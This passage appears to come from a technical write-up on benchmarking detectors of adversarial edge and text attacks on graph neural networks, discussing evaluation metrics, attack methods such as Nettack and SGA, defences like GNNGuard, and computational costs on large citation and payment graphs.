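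Two detectors with the same AUROC can also perform very differently at the thresholds an operator would use. Suppose detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.90. Detector A's scores for attacked and unattacked nodes follow two normal curves with the same spread. Detector B gives 80% of attacked nodes higher scores than any unattacked node, but can't distinguish the other 20% from unattacked nodes.

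| FPR | TPR of detector A | TPR of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 82% |
| 1% | 30% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 80% |

The lower rows are hard to measure on small graphs. Cora has 2,708 nodes, so an FPR of 0.1% means fewer than three false alarms, and one unusual node could change the estimate by a third or more.

Results on citation graphs may not carry over to other networks. In attacks on a GCN after training on Squirrel, a Wikipedia network with low homophily, a single change flipped 2% of targets with Nettack and 62% with FGA. Testing a detector only against Nettack there would show little about how well it catches harmful attacks.

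Ngo and colleagues also included a simple attack, L¹D-RND, which needs no gradients or substitute model. At each step, it randomly chooses whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it samples nodes not yet connected to the target and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the largest total feature values in its neighbourhood. This attack did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion tests of defended models on citation networks, and it would be easy to add to a detector test.

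A perfect robustness score can also be meaningless. On Chameleon, the other Wikipedia network, no attack flipped any label under GNNGuard, because the defence had removed every edge. The test used only targets that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so any classifier that ignored edges would have got the same result, however inaccurate it was overall. A test of the whole system should therefore also report accuracy on all nodes, with and without an attack.

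### Tuning and the choice of model

Many studies attack a GNN with fixed settings, although an operator would normally tune it first. Ngo and colleagues found that tuning changed the attacks' success rate by five percentage points on average and by up to 19. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but some were less vulnerable on Pubmed. Tuning also changes the GNN's outputs, so a detector that uses them needs a new threshold afterward.

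The way the model represents text can matter even more. Lei and colleagues used TextFooler, which replaces individual words, to attack a GCN with MiniLM text features. On Cora, that GCN's accuracy under attack was 57%, while a GCN with RoBERTa features was 87% accurate on the same altered text. An experimenter who tested a detector with the second GCN would mostly measure how the detector responds to failed attacks.

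Better text features also helped GNNGuard, which became one of the strongest defences against edge changes made after training. GNNGuard compares neighbours' features, so better features might also improve similarity-based detectors. But this evidence comes from attacks designed for another model, and GNNGuard did much worse against attacks designed to target GNNGuard itself.

When testing evasion, Ngo and colleagues include the test nodes and their original edges in the training graph, whereas Lei and colleagues hide the test nodes during training because a defence that has seen the clean graph could memorise it. Hiding the test nodes is also better for testing detectors. Otherwise, a detector could flag any edge it hadn't seen before, which would work perfectly in the experiment but would flag every genuine new payment in a live network.

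### Running time on large graphs

Ngo and colleagues also used OGB-arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers and about 1.2 million edges. They could fully test only three of the seven attacks, on two GNNs, within a 120-hour limit. FGA and PGD ran out of memory because they store a number for every pair of nodes. That is about 29 billion numbers, which take up about 115 gigabytes at four bytes each.

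Nettack needed about 21 minutes to find one change for one target, so attacking 1,000 targets this way would take about two weeks. SGA, which searches only a small subgraph around the target, took about half a second per target, so detector tests on large graphs will probably have to use attacks like SGA.

Detection itself can be much faster. Computing prox2 directly requires comparing every pair of a node's neighbours, or about 100 million ordered pairs for a hub with 10,000 neighbours. But for $n$ neighbours with outputs $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the sum can be rearranged as

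$$\sum_{j,k} D(p_j \,\|\, p_k) = n\sum_{j}\sum_c p_{jc}\log p_{jc} - \sum_c\Big(\sum_j p_{jc}\Big)\Big(\sum_k \log p_{kc}\Big).$$

The defender can now add up each neighbour's values once, so the time grows with the number of neighbours instead of its square. Scoring the whole graph takes roughly one pass over its edges.

A defender can run slower methods on flagged nodes only. Node copying, as published, computes the distance between every pair of embeddings, which on OGB-arXiv would need as much memory as FGA. The defender needs only the distances from flagged nodes to all other nodes, which is about 23 million distances for 135 flagged nodes. They also don't have to rerun the GCN on the whole graph for each copy, because a two-layer GCN's output for a node depends only on nodes within two steps of it.

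SFT-auto runs its language model once on every node and again on each flagged node, so more alarms mean more computation, up to two runs per node. Exact verification with GNNev benefits more from a first screening. At five seconds per node, checking the 8,633 wallets flagged in the earlier Ethereum example would take about 12 hours, compared with nine days for all 153,000.

In a live payment network, the defender also has to update scores as new edges arrive. With a two-layer GCN, a new payment can change predictions up to two steps from either account, and prox2 scores up to three steps away. The affected nodes are usually a small part of the graph, but they could include much of the network if one of the accounts trades with a large exchange.
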